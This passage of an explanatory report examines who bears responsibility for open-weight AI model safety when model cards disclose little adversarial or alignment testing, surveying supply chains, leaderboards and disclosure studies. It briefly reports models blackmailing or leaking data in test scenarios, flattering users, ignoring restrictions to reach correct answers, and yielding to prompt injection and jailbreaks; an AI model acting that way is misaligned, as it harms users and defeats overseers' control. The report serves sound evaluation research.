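# Who is responsible for an AI model's safety when its developer discloses little adversarial or alignment testing

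## Who releases AI models, who deploys them, and what gets tested

A developer trains an AI model and decides how to release it, and a deployer puts it to use in a product or service. Developers commonly publish a document with each model, most often a "model card", that describes the model's purpose, test results and limits. Some of these documents contain little about adversarial testing, in which people or programs deliberately try to make the model misbehave, or about alignment testing, which examines whether the model pursues what its developer and users intend. In some, the developer also tells the deployer to do its own testing. There is no single answer to who is then responsible for the model's safety, partly because "responsible" has more than one meaning.

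Suppose a retailer that may never have tested a language model wants an assistant to answer customers' questions about orders and refunds. It picks an open-weight model from near the top of a public ranking. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the billions of numbers the model learns in training, so anyone can download the model, run it on their own machines and alter it. The retailer downloads the model, connects it to its order records and reads the developer's model card. One such card is Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026), which covers an open-weight model that the company released in July 2026 and lists chatbots among its intended uses. In the card, the company tells deployers to evaluate performance, safety and fairness for their own use case, language and population before launch, and to add safeguards such as content filtering and monitoring.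 It also acknowledges that Inkling occasionally complies with role-play and indirectly worded prompts about harmful topics.

### From developer to end user

At least two more parties can come between the developer and the retailer's customers. A hosting platform stores the model's files and its card for others to download. A fine-tuner trains the published model further on its own data to give it a specialty or a tone. It often publishes the result as a new model. Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2024) illustrates these roles with Meta as the developer of Llama 3, Hugging Face as a host, Meditron as a Llama model that others fine-tuned for medicine, and medical patients among the end users. One firm can have several roles. For example, the retailer also becomes a fine-tuner if it trains the model on its old support tickets.

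The supply chain also includes companies upstream of the developer. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported that Thinking Machines used data generated by other open models, including Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in Inkling's final training phase. The retailer cannot trace which behaviors Inkling learned from that data.

Safety information becomes less detailed as a model passes from its developer to the firms that deploy it. NVIDIA, which lists Inkling on its own platform, gives a shortened version of the advice to test and add safeguards and refers readers to the original model card for more. An unaffiliated third party has uploaded its own copy of the weights, also under the name *Inkling*, and likewise refers readers elsewhere for safety notes. Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* advertises one-click deployment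 of the smaller Inkling-Small, so a firm could run that model without opening the card. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) uses a term from legal scholars, the "accountability horizon", for the general problem that each party sees little of the chain beyond its own contractual partners. A retailer that downloads open weights may have had no dealings with the developer beyond accepting its licence.

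### Open weights and hosted access

A developer can also keep the weights private and let customers use the model only through its own service, which changes what each party can see and do.

| Party | When the weights are open | When the model is available only through the developer's service |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Sees nothing of how people use downloaded copies. Can publish a better version but cannot recall the old one. | Can monitor use, patch or withdraw the model, adjust filters and ban accounts. |
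| Hosting platform | Sees the files, the card and the number of downloads. Can take down a page, but not the copies people already have. | Has no files to host, because the developer runs the model itself. |
| Fine-tuner | Can change any of the weights, including those behind the model's refusals. | Can train the model only if the developer offers a fine-tuning service, and on the developer's terms. |
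| Deployer | Sees its own users' conversations. Can examine and alter the model, choose when to update it, and add or remove filters. | Sees its own users' conversations. Can add instructions and filters around the model, but cannot inspect its weights. |
| End user | Sees the answers, and controls only what they type. | The same. |

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares a hosted model and an open-weight model, both released by OpenAI. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the hosted model, then returned to the previous version after outside evaluators found that the updated model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, the open-weight model, which had more than three million downloads a month when the paper was written. Account bans also depend on the developer's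 control of the system. CBS News reported in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* that Anthropic could ban users whose activity might have supported biological weapons development because the company oversees the system Claude runs on. A licence that forbids harmful uses is a weak substitute for this control. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used in military applications that their licence prohibited.

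Hosted services also have protections outside the model's weights. For example, xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) describes a safety instruction that the company inserts before every conversation. A firm that downloads a model has to add such protections itself, and OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) warns that some firms will need extra safeguards to replicate those in its hosted products.

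The retailer's own fine-tuning could also make the model less safe. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which harmless, commonly used training data eroded a model's safety training. Fine-tuning on the support tickets could therefore weaken the refusals that the developer measured for the card, and nobody would know unless the retailer tested the model again. If the developer later publishes a fix, it helps only those who install it.

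In return, the retailer can keep customer data on its own premises, and outside researchers can check the developer's claims against the model itself. Tse and colleagues note that customers can override the guardrails of hosted models too, through fine-tuning services. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* treats such services as a middle stage, in which customers train the model on their own data while the provider keeps the weights, monitors use and can revoke access.

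### Model cards

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed the model card, a record of one or two pages. Its template has nine sections, from intended use to caveats, and was mainly meant to show whether a model works equally well for different groups of people. A section on out-of-scope uses was inspired by warning labels on food and toys. The paper's two worked examples were a detector of smiles in photographs and a detector of toxic comments. Neither was a general-purpose model that users could prompt into misbehaving, and *EvalCards* (2025) notes that the template has no dedicated place for safety evaluations. Later templates include safety topics but don't always require developers to cover them. Hugging Face's *Annotated Model Card Template* marks its section on societal harm as optional, and Google's *Explore a model card* lists adversarial testing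 "where relevant". Some developers now publish a longer document, the system card, which also covers the safeguards around the model. OpenAI called its gpt-oss document a model card because other firms would build the surrounding systems and make their own safety decisions. In *Inkling* (2026), the software developer Simon Willison described Inkling's model card as "much shorter" than he had come to expect from American AI labs. According to *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, cards often fail to give deployers adequate information about safety.

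### Four kinds of test

A capability benchmark measures how well a model performs a task. GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, is a common one.

A refusal test, such as StrongREJECT, measures whether a model turns down plainly harmful requests. The makers of such a test compile a list of these requests, and an evaluator, often another model, judges each answer safe or unsafe (*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, 2026).

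In an adversarial test, the tester tries to get past the model's defences, for example with role-play, a false pretext or instructions hidden in a document the model will read. The FORTRESS benchmark has an adversarial part and a benign part that tests whether models refuse harmless requests.

An alignment test doesn't require anyone to attack the model. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) used fictional scenarios in which a model could blackmail someone or leak information, and recorded what it did over 100 decisions. Mistral-Large blackmailed someone or leaked information in 85% of them, and o3-mini did so in 1%.

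The results table in the Inkling card gives little reason to expect that a model which does well on one of these tests will do well on the others. Inkling and DeepSeek V4 Pro, another open-weight model, scored 87.2% and 88.8% on GPQA Diamond, and both scored 98.6% on StrongREJECT. But on the adversarial part of FORTRESS, where a higher score is safer, Inkling scored 78.0% and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 36.0%. Kimi K2.6 had the best GPQA Diamond and StrongREJECT scores of the six open-weight models in the table but came fourth on FORTRESS Adversarial.

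Thinking Machines Lab made these measurements itself, and its own model scores higher than the other open ones on the adversarial test, so the exact gaps deserve some caution. Self-reporting is less likely to explain the StrongREJECT results, where all six models score between 98.5% and 99.8%, a range so narrow that it barely helps a deployer choose between them. *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (2026) suggests that such a test can mislead because a model may refuse a request that looks like harmful requests it has seen before, but may comply with the same request in a different literary style.

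Working outside the companies, Wang and colleagues ran up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 through four safety tests for agents, which are models that act through tools. Eighteen models completed three of the tests, and their rankings differed from test to test. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, ranked first on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent carries out. It ranked second from last on InjecAgent, which measures whether an agent obeys instructions an attacker has planted in the material it reads. This may be partly because AgentHarm counts a failed attempt as safe, so a model can score well because it lacks the skill to complete the task.

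The researchers also compared the models' scores with their conduct in the blackmail scenarios. More capable models did better at ordinary customer-service tasks (a rank correlation of +0.60, on a scale from −1 to +1) and worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks (−0.44), although the second figure shrank to −0.16 on a wider panel of 40 models. The researchers found no link between AgentHarm or InjecAgent scores and that conduct that they could distinguish from chance, but with only about 20 models they could easily have missed a moderate one. Tests of similar behaviour do agree with each other. AgentHarm and a separate jailbreak test (a jailbreak is a prompt that gets round a model's refusals) both measure compliance with harmful requests, and their scores correlated at +0.72 after an adjustment for capability.

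So the retailer needs to know which kind of test produced a given score. Adversarial results matter from the first day, because strangers will type into the assistant. Alignment results matter more once the assistant can issue refunds or change orders by itself. Thinking Machines Lab had an outside organisation, Apollo Research, test Inkling for scheming and sabotage before release, but the three safety rows in the model card's results table all concern how the model handles requests.

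### Three senses of "responsible"

Suppose a customer sends the retailer's assistant a cleverly worded message and the assistant reveals another customer's address. People who ask who was responsible may mean who could have prevented it. The developer could have trained the model more to resist such messages, but only before release, because it had no access to the retailer's copy afterwards. The retailer could have tried the attack before launch, filtered the assistant's answers, or not given the assistant access to other customers' records.

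People who ask who is responsible may instead mean who ought to have prevented the harm, which is a question of ethics and good practice. Partnership on AI divides this responsibility by measure. It gives developers the lead on safety and misuse evaluations, with support from fine-tuners and application developers, and it asks fine-tuners and application developers to add safeguards for particular uses. In *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct*, Meta assigns responsibility for uses beyond what it supports or has tested to "developers", by which it means firms that build on its model. They are responsible for safe use in languages other than the twelve supported ones. If they have the model interpret more than five input images, they are responsible for mitigating the risks and should do additional testing. NVIDIA calls trustworthy AI "a shared responsibility", which doesn't specify who does what.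 Meta has an interest in who does this work, and a retailer that is told to do it may not have the skill.

People who ask who is responsible may instead mean who is legally answerable, to a regulator or to a customer whose address was leaked. Statutes and contracts decide that, regardless of what the model card contains. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains, for example, that EU law assigns duties to several parties along the supply chain.

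The party held responsible for a risk may not be the one that could have addressed it. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) describes this problem for firms that use AI in regulated work. The law expects the firm to manage the system's risks, but its suppliers may have kept what they knew confidential or not known they had created a risk, or the risk may have arisen only when their components were combined. The retailer could be held responsible for a weakness that the developer saw in testing and left out of the model card.

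## How deployers choose models, and what rankings leave out

The retailer picked its model from near the top of a leaderboard, a public ranking of models by test scores or users' votes. Two interview studies from 2026 suggest that many people who select models don't use leaderboards much, because they have never heard of them or can't interpret the scores. They turn to simpler signals, such as a colleague's recommendation or the number of downloads, but these may provide no more information about safety than a leaderboard does.

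### How people say they choose

Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026), in *The Trust Paradox*, interviewed eight computer science graduate students and postdocs, recruited through the University of Waterloo and personal contacts. Seven relied mainly on recommendations from people they knew or trusted to choose models, and one of them estimated that such recommendations accounted for 90% of choices. A computer systems researcher used ChatGPT because it was the first model to catch on in the lab. The participants trusted their peers most, then outside evaluators, and developers least.

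The paper's own tally only partly supports its main finding, reflected in the title, that all eight participants distrusted rankings but still used them to narrow down the candidates. The tally attributes this mixture of distrust and use to six people and lists only three who used a ranking as a filter. Five of the eight had known little or nothing about leaderboards beforehand, and the interviewer showed participants examples, so some of the distrust may have been a first reaction.

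Seven participants wanted leaderboards to show what each model costs. Only the systems and privacy researchers, whose field involves studying attackers, asked for adversarial robustness benchmarks. A deployer without a security background may not notice that these benchmarks are missing.

*From Values to Benchmarks* (Samson, Gornishka and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 people at the City of Amsterdam, including data scientists, product owners, managers and policymakers. The interviewees found existing leaderboards hard to navigate. Even technical staff struggled to relate a score on a well-known benchmark to their own projects. They said that raw scores would make them more inclined to take the highest-scoring model and disregard others that might do the job equally well and fit the city's values better. They were predicting their own behaviour, and the study didn't observe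 any choices.

The city responded by building its own comparison of more than 30 models for government use in Dutch. An advisory board of nine internal experts helped decide what to measure, and seven of them first rated ten values, including safety. The final comparison covers six dimensions: factuality, honesty (whether a model signals the limits of its knowledge), social bias, energy consumption, cost and openness about training data. The board gave the handling of violent or harmful language a lower priority, and none of the six dimensions tests adversarial robustness. Although the city deliberately looked beyond capability, its comparison doesn't show staff which model is easiest to manipulate.

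Neither sample represents companies. The Waterloo participants choose models for research, and the Amsterdam staff work for one large public body with commitments on inclusion and sustainability that a retailer may not share. Sadeghi and colleagues write that companies often rely on ranking platforms, but at least three of the four works they cite for this are studies of ranking methods rather than companies. It is therefore uncertain how often a firm like the retailer simply takes the top-ranked model.

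### Downloads as a guide to quality

A firm that doesn't consult leaderboards may still see a model's download count, which Hugging Face displays on the model's page. In *Model Hubs and Beyond*, Kadasi, Kondam and colleagues (2025) examined whether popular models perform better. They took the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face for sentiment analysis, the task of classifying a text as positive, negative or neutral. They ran the models on tweets, Amazon reviews and sentences about finance, and compared each model's rank by downloads with its rank by score.

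The two rankings were only weakly correlated, with coefficients between 0.09 and 0.27 on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. When the researchers fine-tuned every model on the same data before testing it, the correlations turned slightly negative for the easier texts and stayed slightly positive for the hardest ones. A firm that plans to fine-tune a model would learn almost nothing from download counts about which model will perform best.

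The paper's example of a popular model that performs poorly is less convincing. The model german-sentiment-bert ranked 12th by downloads and 266th by its score on the easier tweets, but it is a German-language model and the tweets are in English. People may have had good reason to download it for a purpose the test didn't measure, and the researchers mention specialised use as one explanation for the weak correlations.

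Kadasi and colleagues also found that, among models whose cards gave a usable score, about 88% scored lower in the researchers' tests than on the card. They describe this as about 88% of model authors overstating performance, but the figure leaves out the roughly 60% of models whose cards gave no score. A lower score doesn't prove that the author exaggerated. Almost none of the cards described their test data in enough detail for the researchers to repeat the test, so they used similar data, and models often do worse on unfamiliar data.

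On 1,000 Reddit comments collected for the study, the models' average F1 score (a measure of accuracy that accounts for both false alarms and missed cases) was 0.41, while the average in the cards was 0.74. Some of this gap may come from the comments, since the four students who labelled them agreed only moderately about which were positive or negative. The retailer should expect a similar drop when it moves from published scores to its own customers' messages, although a sentiment classifier is a much simpler product than a general-purpose language model. The more popular models in this sample had fuller cards, but the study didn't test whether any of the models were safe.

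### What goes into a ranking

Some leaderboards use fixed sets of questions and others use people's votes. Chatbot Arena is the best-known ranking by votes. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two models without knowing which models they are, and votes for the better answer. A statistical method then turns many such votes into one rating per model. A common choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the chance of one model beating another depends only on the difference between their ratings. On the scale that chess players use, the formula is

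P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

where R_A and R_B are the two ratings. If A's rating is 100 points higher than B's, A should win about 64% of their contests. A lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of ten to one.

This calculation uses only people's votes for the answer they preferred. Nobody systematically attacks the models or checks what they do when they could cause harm. Some visitors may try a jailbreak, but a visitor who wanted the forbidden answer could vote for the model that gave it, raising the rating of the less robust model.

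All eight Waterloo participants preferred rankings based on votes to fixed tests, partly because the prompts come from real users and partly because developers can train a model to do well on a fixed test. However, Sadeghi and colleagues cite research in which removing a tiny fraction of the votes changed which model came first. They also describe how Meta tested many private versions on Chatbot Arena before releasing Llama 4, and submitted an experimental version, tuned for chat, that differed substantially from the one it released. A firm that downloaded Llama 4 because of that ranking would have run a different model from the one people had voted for.

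Other rankings combine several benchmarks into one score. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples: the index of Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, and Open LLM Leaderboard v2, which combines six separately maintained benchmarks. A combined score can reflect robustness only if one of its benchmarks tests it, so a buyer has to check which benchmarks are included. Even an included adversarial test would have limited influence. If six benchmarks counted equally, a model that scored 30 points lower than its rival on the adversarial one would lose only five points overall, and higher scores on the other benchmarks could make up the difference.

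### GLM-5.2, a highly ranked model with mixed safety results

GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, is a useful test of whether a model's rank indicates anything about its robustness, because several organisations examined it. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, a 2026 DeepLearning.AI article, called it the top open model. The UK's AI Security Institute measured its skill at cyberattacks in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as the leading closed models released four to seven months earlier.

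The nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind leading American models on cyber and biology tasks. But GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks or the biology tasks with potential for misuse, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, which relies on TechCrunch's reporting. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't complete the cyber benchmark on it.

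This is strong evidence that a capable model can lack refusals, but SaferAI's result doesn't cover adversarial robustness. It is also unclear how SaferAI placed GLM-5.2 a few months behind Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber tasks if it never finished the cyber benchmark on Opus, though AISI's similar estimate makes the overall conclusion more believable. The Next Web doesn't report how many tasks SaferAI set, how it worded them, or whether it ran the downloaded weights or used Z.ai's hosted service, where Z.ai can add its own filters.

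The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, gives much more detail about its tests in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). It downloaded the weights and ran them on its own servers, as the retailer would, and it left the model's trained refusals in place.

| What CAISI tested | Result for GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|
| 30 cyber requests with an openly malicious purpose | Refused most of them, even with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks |
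| 10 tasks that require an agent to develop a working software exploit | Refused none |
| Sensitive biology questions | Answered more than the US models did, but fewer than other Chinese models |
| 31 publicly available attacks that try to hijack an agent through emails, calendar events or documents | No attack succeeded |
| Hijacking attacks that an automated system developed for each model | Withstood more attempts than other open-weight models, but fewer than closed US models |

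These results help explain SaferAI's. GLM-5.2 refused openly malicious requests but complied with technical tasks that had no stated bad purpose. In CAISI's exploit tasks, the model receives a vulnerable version of the engine that runs code in Chrome, along with the patch that fixes it, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. Defenders do such work too, so it isn't obvious that a model should always refuse. The Next Web notes that when OpenAI's systems breached Hugging Face, the company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself.

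When CAISI compared GLM-5.2 with American models, it tested the American models with their developers' outer filters switched on, as the public would use them, but ran GLM-5.2 from the weights alone. Some of the difference in refusals may therefore come from the filters rather than the models. This is still the relevant comparison for a deployer choosing between a hosted model and downloaded weights, because the filters come with the hosted service.

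A deployer can't work out a model's robustness from its rank, but it would be too strong to claim that rank gives no information about robustness. The open model that CAISI judged probably the most capable at its release was also probably more robust to hijacking than other open models. One model can't show whether capability and robustness usually go together, and DeepSeek V4 Pro is a counterexample because it beat Inkling on science questions but did far worse on an adversarial test.

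Which safety result the deployer looks at also matters. The hijacking tests are the most relevant to the retailer's assistant because it can access order records. The retailer has little reason to care whether the model would write a browser exploit when asked, unless it worries that customers would use the assistant for that. If the retailer had rejected GLM-5.2 because of SaferAI's finding alone, it might have chosen another open model that is easier to hijack.

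A deployer would have had to wait for results on agent hijacking and safeguards. Z.ai reported none of its own, and CAISI's assessment is dated about three weeks after the release.

Ranking by correct answers can also hide alignment problems. The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3, the next model in the series, and in one evaluation told it not to reproduce code from memory. Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests* reports that the model repeatedly reproduced code anyway and arrived at correct answers. An evaluator who checked only the answers would have counted these runs as successes. Irregular recommended that organisations measure both how well a model performs and whether it obeys restrictions before giving it more access or autonomy. The retailer would face a comparable failure if its assistant resolved a complaint by issuing an unauthorised refund.

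### A hypothetical choice between two models

Suppose the retailer has narrowed its choice to two models and has found or measured two numbers for each. The models and numbers are hypothetical.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Customer requests handled correctly | 82% | 78% |
| Attempts to plant instructions that the model resisted | 71% | 94% |

If the retailer goes by the first row alone, it picks A. If it first requires models to resist at least 90% of the attacks, it removes A, ranks the rest by the first row, and picks B.

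The retailer could instead combine the two rows into a weighted average, as a composite index does, but then the choice would depend on the weight. A wins 80.9 to 79.6 if robustness counts for 10%, but B wins 81.2 to 79.8 if it counts for 20%. The result changes at about 15%, and few people would have a firm view on whether the right weight is above or below that. With a minimum requirement, the retailer has to decide how many successful attacks it can tolerate, which is a more concrete question.

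The requirement also creates more work for employees, who have to take over when the assistant fails. If the assistant has 10,000 conversations a month, B fails on 400 more of them than A. If ten of the conversations contain an attack, about 2.9 attacks a month succeed against A and 0.6 against B. The retailer is accepting roughly 174 extra handovers for each successful attack it prevents. That seems worthwhile if a successful attack exposes a customer's address and payment history, but probably not if it only makes the assistant say something silly.

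This calculation assumes each attacker tries once. Real attackers can try again, which favours B. If an attacker makes five different attempts, each with the same independent chance of success, A resists all five 18% of the time and B 73% of the time. Attackers may also be more skilled than whoever designed the test, in which case both models would do worse than the table suggests.

If neither model had reached 90%, the retailer would have been better off limiting the assistant's access to order records than lowering the requirement.

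### The case for rankings, and what Evaluation Cards add

The retailer would still have needed a ranking to narrow thousands of models down to two, since leaderboards are free and testing dozens of models is expensive. A good leaderboard also tests every model the same way, while the results in different developers' announcements may come from different procedures.

Organisations independent of the developer often run the comparisons, and this can make a large difference to the results. Z.ai described GLM-5.2's coding ability as roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8. CAISI found it significantly less capable than the older Opus 4.6 on a software benchmark that CAISI had built. GLM-5.2 scored 5.7 points below OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on SWE-bench Verified, a public benchmark whose problems may have appeared in models' training data, and 36.3 points below it on CAISI's unpublished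 PortBench. The two benchmarks test different skills, so prior exposure to the public problems may explain only part of the difference. Still, a buyer who had seen only the public scores would have thought the models much closer than they were on PortBench.

Rankings are therefore a reasonable way to make a shortlist. But if the retailer wants to add a robustness requirement, it will probably have to take the robustness score from a different source than the capability score. Reuel and colleagues present a tool for this situation called Evaluation Cards, which is separate from the EvalCards template. The tool gathers published results from leaderboards, developers and independent evaluators, and it covered 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results when the paper appeared.

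The tool shows readers what each score measures and who reported it. The paper gives the example of a claim that GPT-5 scores 0.994 on MATH, a family of mathematics benchmarks. The tool shows that this number is the accuracy on one advanced portion of a 500-problem version, as reported by Artificial Analysis. It also shows whether the settings needed to repeat the test are public, how well the benchmark is documented, and whether results from different sources disagree. A summary view presents this in plain language for readers without technical training, such as the Amsterdam staff who couldn't interpret raw scores.

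When Reuel and colleagues applied the tool to the public record, 96.5% of the results lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. Of the 181 measurements that several organisations had reported, 94 differed by more than the paper's threshold of 5%. The threshold ignores chance variation between runs, so some of these disagreements may mean little. Still, a retailer that requires 90% and finds a published score of 92% shouldn't assume that another evaluator would have got the same result.

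The figures on independence are more encouraging. Results that came only from the developer made up 15.1% of published results on agent benchmarks and 0.8% on safety benchmarks. Most models may still lack an independent safety result, because these percentages cover only results that have been published.

Evaluation Cards can't supply results for tests nobody has run. If no outside organisation has published an adversarial result for a model on the retailer's shortlist, the retailer has to look for one in the developer's release documents or run the test itself. Evaluation Cards also give no grades and set no pass mark, so the retailer would have to choose its own minimum.

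## How much safety testing release documents disclose

A popular open-weight model almost certainly comes with a model card, which probably mentions safety but is much less likely to include test results that a deployer can use. Surveys of release documents have found some safety information for anywhere from about 2% to 75% of models, depending on which models the researchers examined and what they counted as disclosure.

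### The 500 most downloaded open-weight models

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* reports the survey closest to the retailer's situation, which covers the 500 most downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026. Of these, 99.6% had a model card, 85.0% had an explicit licence, 75.2% had safety-specific fields, and 21.2% had an acceptable use policy (a developer's list of forbidden uses).

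The researchers measured safety content by searching the cards for keywords from a risk framework published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. A card counted if it contained a listed word, even in a statement that nobody had tested the model's security. They found information-security terms in 288 cards, terms about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons in 256, and terms about harmful bias in 183. Some of the matches may be incidental, since it would be surprising if half of these cards really discussed such weapons. When the researchers read the safety sections, they found that many included a warning that the model may generate harmful content but no description of any test, any failure that the developer observed, or the kinds of attack that weaken the model's refusals.

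The share covered by acceptable use policies would have been about 40% if the researchers had counted Alibaba's published policy for its Qwen models, which make up 19.2% of the sample. They left it out because neither the cards nor the licences refer to it. The lower figure is the better guide for a retailer that reads only the card.

The researchers found that downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in how many governance-related keywords a model's card contained. The developer's identity was a much better predictor. Cards from Meta and Google tended to contain many of the keywords, while cards for Qwen models contained few. *ES-Trace* (2026) reports a similar pattern in disclosure about the ethical sourcing of code-generating models. Scores within a family of models differed by at most 0.65 points, while the family averages ranged from 0.87 to 2.58. A deployer that has read one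 of a developer's cards therefore has a fair idea of how thorough the next one will be.

### Hugging Face as a whole

The percentages are much lower outside the most popular models. *Responsible AI in the OSS* (Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues) examined 456,545 deployable models that were on Hugging Face in June 2024. Only 15.9% had documentation of an evaluation, and 2.2% had documentation of risks or limitations.

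The researchers used a tool that checks whether someone has filled in the relevant sections of a card. They also removed placeholder text such as "More information needed", which some software inserts when it creates a card. After removing it, they found much less risk documentation than earlier research had reported.

Most of these models would not reach the retailer's shortlist. Individuals contributed about 88% of them, and only about 5% were used in a downstream application. The researchers also excluded repositories that restrict access to their files, which may have removed some well-documented models from large companies. The 2.2% figure therefore mostly reflects hobby projects and experiments, and is a poor guide to models from established developers.

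Chakraborti and colleagues then narrowed the sample to 7,092 models with public training data and a known size. Of these, 23.2% had a documented evaluation and 7.9% had documented risks. The odds of having documented risks were about 2.5 times as high for models with a documented evaluation as for those without one.

The relationship was different for leaderboard scores. Among 789 models that had competed on the first Open LLM Leaderboard, the higher scorers were less likely to have their risks documented. An increase of one standard deviation in a model's average score was associated with 53% lower odds of documentation. For a model with the group's average likelihood of 8.7%, this would mean a drop to about 4%.

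This result is worrying for firms that choose a model from the top of a ranking, but the evidence is limited. Only about 70 of the 789 models had any risk documentation, and the researchers used them to estimate the effects of more than 20 variables at once. The leaderboard also closed in June 2024, and the sample excludes models whose developers kept the training data private.

### Brief mentions and detailed results

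*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) graded the detail in 100 Hugging Face model cards, labelling each topic as detailed, mentioned only, or absent. More than 90% of the cards covered the model's architecture, computing requirements and performance metrics. About 65% covered safety evaluation, but often superficially. Information may also be hard to find, because the cards used 947 different section names, including 97 for usage information.

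Mamirov and colleagues also scored 50 models on a 100-point scale, using all the public information they could find. A program searched the web for each topic, and three language models voted on how complete the information was. xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic scored about 80%, while most developers scored below 60%. The models lost the most points on deceptive behaviour, a subject for alignment testing. Together, they lost 148 of the 200 points available for that topic.

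A developer could report no adversarial testing and still score 93, because jailbreaks, adversarial robustness and red-teaming results are together worth only seven points.

In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) graded 186 reports that developers published at release on seven topics, including bias, privacy, environmental impact and "sensitive content", which includes hate speech and violence. A report scored 0 on a topic if it gave no evaluation, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a concrete result with little explanation of the method, and 3 for enough detail to interpret the result. Developers' reports averaged 0.77, while those from outside evaluators averaged 2.64.

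Part of this gap comes from how the researchers collected the reports. They searched for outside studies that evaluated these topics, but included developers' reports whether or not they covered those topics. Even without the comparison, the developers' score is low, because it is below the score for a vague mention.

Developers reported more consistently on sensitive content, the topic closest to the retailer's concerns, than on other topics. Their averages still varied widely in a comparison of 16 developers, from 2.0 for Google to 0 for EleutherAI. Reuel and colleagues also found that many developers had started disclosing less. Meta reported bias tests in detail for its first two Llama models but only mentioned them vaguely for its most recent release. The decline hasn't been steady, since the average across all topics rose from 0.28 for models released in the second quarter of 2025 to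 0.66 for those released in the third.

### Tests designed for open-weight models

A developer can publish many results and still leave out the risks that come with open weights. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), a review for the American research organisation RAND, argues that existing evaluation practices mostly suit closed models. It proposes four practices for open-weight models and checks whether 37 model families released between January 2025 and April 2026 followed them. One family fulfilled all four and most fulfilled none. A single demanding practice can't explain why only one family fulfilled all four, because most families would then have fulfilled the other three.

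Before releasing an open-weight model, a developer can retrain it to remove the safeguards, as any user could after release, and measure what the altered model can do. In a paper on open technical problems in managing open-weight models, Stephen Casper, who also co-wrote the RAND review, and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, gpt-oss is the only frontier open-weight model with published results from such a test. They add that an attack of this kind may take minutes and cost tens of dollars, even against a model that resists thousands of steps of retraining.

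This gap matters more to the public than to the retailer, because the retailer's customers can't change its assistant's weights. The retailer should worry more about missing results on jailbreaks and planted instructions.

### What the most detailed reports leave out

Even the longest release documents omit information that readers need to interpret the test results. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) examines how the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro describe tests of whether a model has knowledge that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. These reports were among the most detailed of spring 2025. The tests measure capability, so the study doesn't show how well the companies report adversarial testing.

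The researchers compared each report with STREAM, a checklist that McCaslin and others proposed after the reports came out. For 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one report fully or partly met the standard, but no report met the other seven. None gave an example question from a test, fully described how the testers had drawn out the model's best performance, or specified what evidence would overturn the company's conclusion. The reports disclosed less about any single test than the combined total suggests. For any one test, the Gemini report fully or partly met at most five of the 19 applicable criteria.

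Some omissions could change a reader's conclusion. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, which suggests no improvement. OpenAI used a version with one correct answer per question. When the test's makers later ran their recommended version, which requires the model to find every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

The Gemini report compared the model with earlier Gemini models but not with human experts. Reed and colleagues added the expert scores and found that Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. One of the expert scores came from a harder version of the test, so that comparison is approximate.

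A retailer will probably find similar gaps in adversarial results. A model card may state that the model resisted 95% of attacks but not how many attempts the testers made, how skilled they were, or whether the developer's filters were on. That figure would be much less useful than a lower one reported with those details.

### Why the surveys disagree

The surveys differ most in what they count as disclosure. The top row of this table shows two sentences, either of which might appear in a model card.

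| Survey | "This model may produce harmful content." | "The model refused 98% of the prompts in [a named safety benchmark]." |
|---|---|---|
| *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* | Counts if it contains a listed keyword | Counts if it contains a listed keyword |
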